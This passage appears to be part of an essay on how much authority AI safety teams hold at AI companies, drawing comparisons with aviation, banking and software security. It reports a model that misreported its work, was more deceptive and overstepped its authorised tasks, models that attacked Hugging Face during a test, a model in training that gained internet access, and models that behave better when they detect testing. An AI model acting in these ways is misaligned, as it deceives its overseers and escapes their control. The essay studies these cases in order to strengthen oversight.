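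In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful ones carry on. But safety staff could cite the old pledge when arguing for a pause. Now they also have to show that the company is far enough ahead, and they are unlikely to be the experts on that.

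At Google DeepMind, internal councils decide whether a model is safe enough for general release. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for a review of the safety evidence before a model with dangerous abilities is released. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the council on advanced AI, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired another on responsibility and safety. Both worked under the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who is also responsible for the models.

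A required step before release also comes too late for some dangers. A bad batch of tablets harms nobody until it leaves the warehouse, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. Safety staff therefore need a say in training and internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

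### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

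In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a trade-off between laziness, where a model gives up at every obstacle, and persistence, where it never gives up and may do things nobody allowed. The model was less lazy than earlier ones.

OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that delayed the model, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. If so, this is one of the clearest public cases of safety tests changing a release at an AI company. It is weaker evidence of how much power the safety team has. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and its executives were due to meet the president the next day, so a release would have been awkward anyway. Product managers may also have wanted the delay,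 because customers dislike a coding assistant that misreports its work. A better test of the safety team's power would be a model that customers would love and that only the safety team wanted to stop.

The decision did not stop OpenAI's other releases. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a system card for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, four weeks later.

### Authority from outside

AI safety teams can't get delegated authority like that of Boeing's engineers, because no American regulator has licensing power over AI models to delegate. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to sign off before a model is released.

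Governments have sometimes intervened directly. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A request like this can help a safety team that already wanted a slower release, but it does little for a team worried about something officials haven't noticed.

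Outside evaluators may be a more practical substitute. Amodei has called for outsiders to evaluate the industry's models, and Altman endorsed the idea. A safety researcher in regular contact with an evaluator could raise concerns outside the company, as Boeing's delegated engineers now can with their FAA specialists. Unlike those engineers, she would still have no published rule to cite.

### Rank and reporting lines

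In its July reorganisation, OpenAI put safety and research under one executive because, Chen said, safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The banks that did better in 2007 also kept their risk staff close to the business. But a head of safety whose boss is responsible for research progress could have the same trouble as Washington Mutual's risk officer for home loans.

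Judging by Ellul and Yerramilli's results for banks, regular access to an active board committee would probably help Jain more than a higher title. Such a committee needs current information, which Ronald Cathcart feared his own board was not getting. An AI company could have its head of safety present test results to the committee before each major release, with no other executive able to remove the item from the agenda. Under a rule like Europe's for banks, the company would also need its directors' approval to dismiss the head of safety. A worried director could arrange these changes, unlike the ten worried employees.

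### What changed after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI executives told two worried employees that the tests could not wait. A few months later, in August 2026, the company paused some of its training for two weeks and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Many research projects stayed on hold until they met a tougher security standard. Until then, Glaese said, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

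The company's new monitoring also added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That probably means 20% on top of the work being monitored, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3% that Shlegeris's critics thought too generous. But it is far more than ten employees could have obtained by asking. One of Reuters' sources said a product executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

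On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access through a fault in the network's settings. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November post. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research team to build its own off switch.

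If Microsoft's experience is a guide, Control Room will outlast the framework's new wording, because removing Control Room would take deliberate work. It still depends on someone being willing to give the instruction. A safety team at any developer should have a list of such changes ready, since the next incident may happen at a competitor. OpenAI's list would have included monitoring during tests, thanks to the two employees.

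OpenAI and Anthropic still face pressure not to tighten security. Both plan to sell shares to the public, and Reuters notes that more security could slow their research and complicate those plans.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of these methods took years to work at other companies. Hydro One's risk team, for example, needed about five years to make its scoring method routine. An AI company that releases a major model every two months would release 30 in that time, so its safety team has to prefer methods that work within a release or two, such as running the tests, over those that depend on a reputation built over years.

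People in AI also disagree about what counts as dangerous and how serious the danger is. Drug and aircraft inspectors can measure the strength of a tablet or a bracket against a fixed limit. OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. CBS News quotes a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI who thinks AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and Nvidia's chief executive, who dismisses such warnings as "doomsday narratives".

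Even when a standard is clear, it can be hard to test whether a model meets it. Suppose a model seriously oversteps its instructions in one task out of 2,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has only a 39% chance of catching this at least once (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will overstep about 500 times a day. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they do with customers. A product manager can therefore have honest reasons to doubt the safety team's results.

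The most serious difference is that some of the harms these teams worry about may be impossible to recover from. Aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes, and Microsoft's security staff gained power because of worms that customers recovered from. If a model escaped for good or helped someone start a pandemic, the safety team might never get to use the authority it gained. The incidents of 2026 suggest that smaller failures can come first and can change what a company does. A safety team can't be sure they always will come first, so it has reason to treat a minor escape from a test as a warning, as the airlines should have treated the United crew's near miss in 1974.
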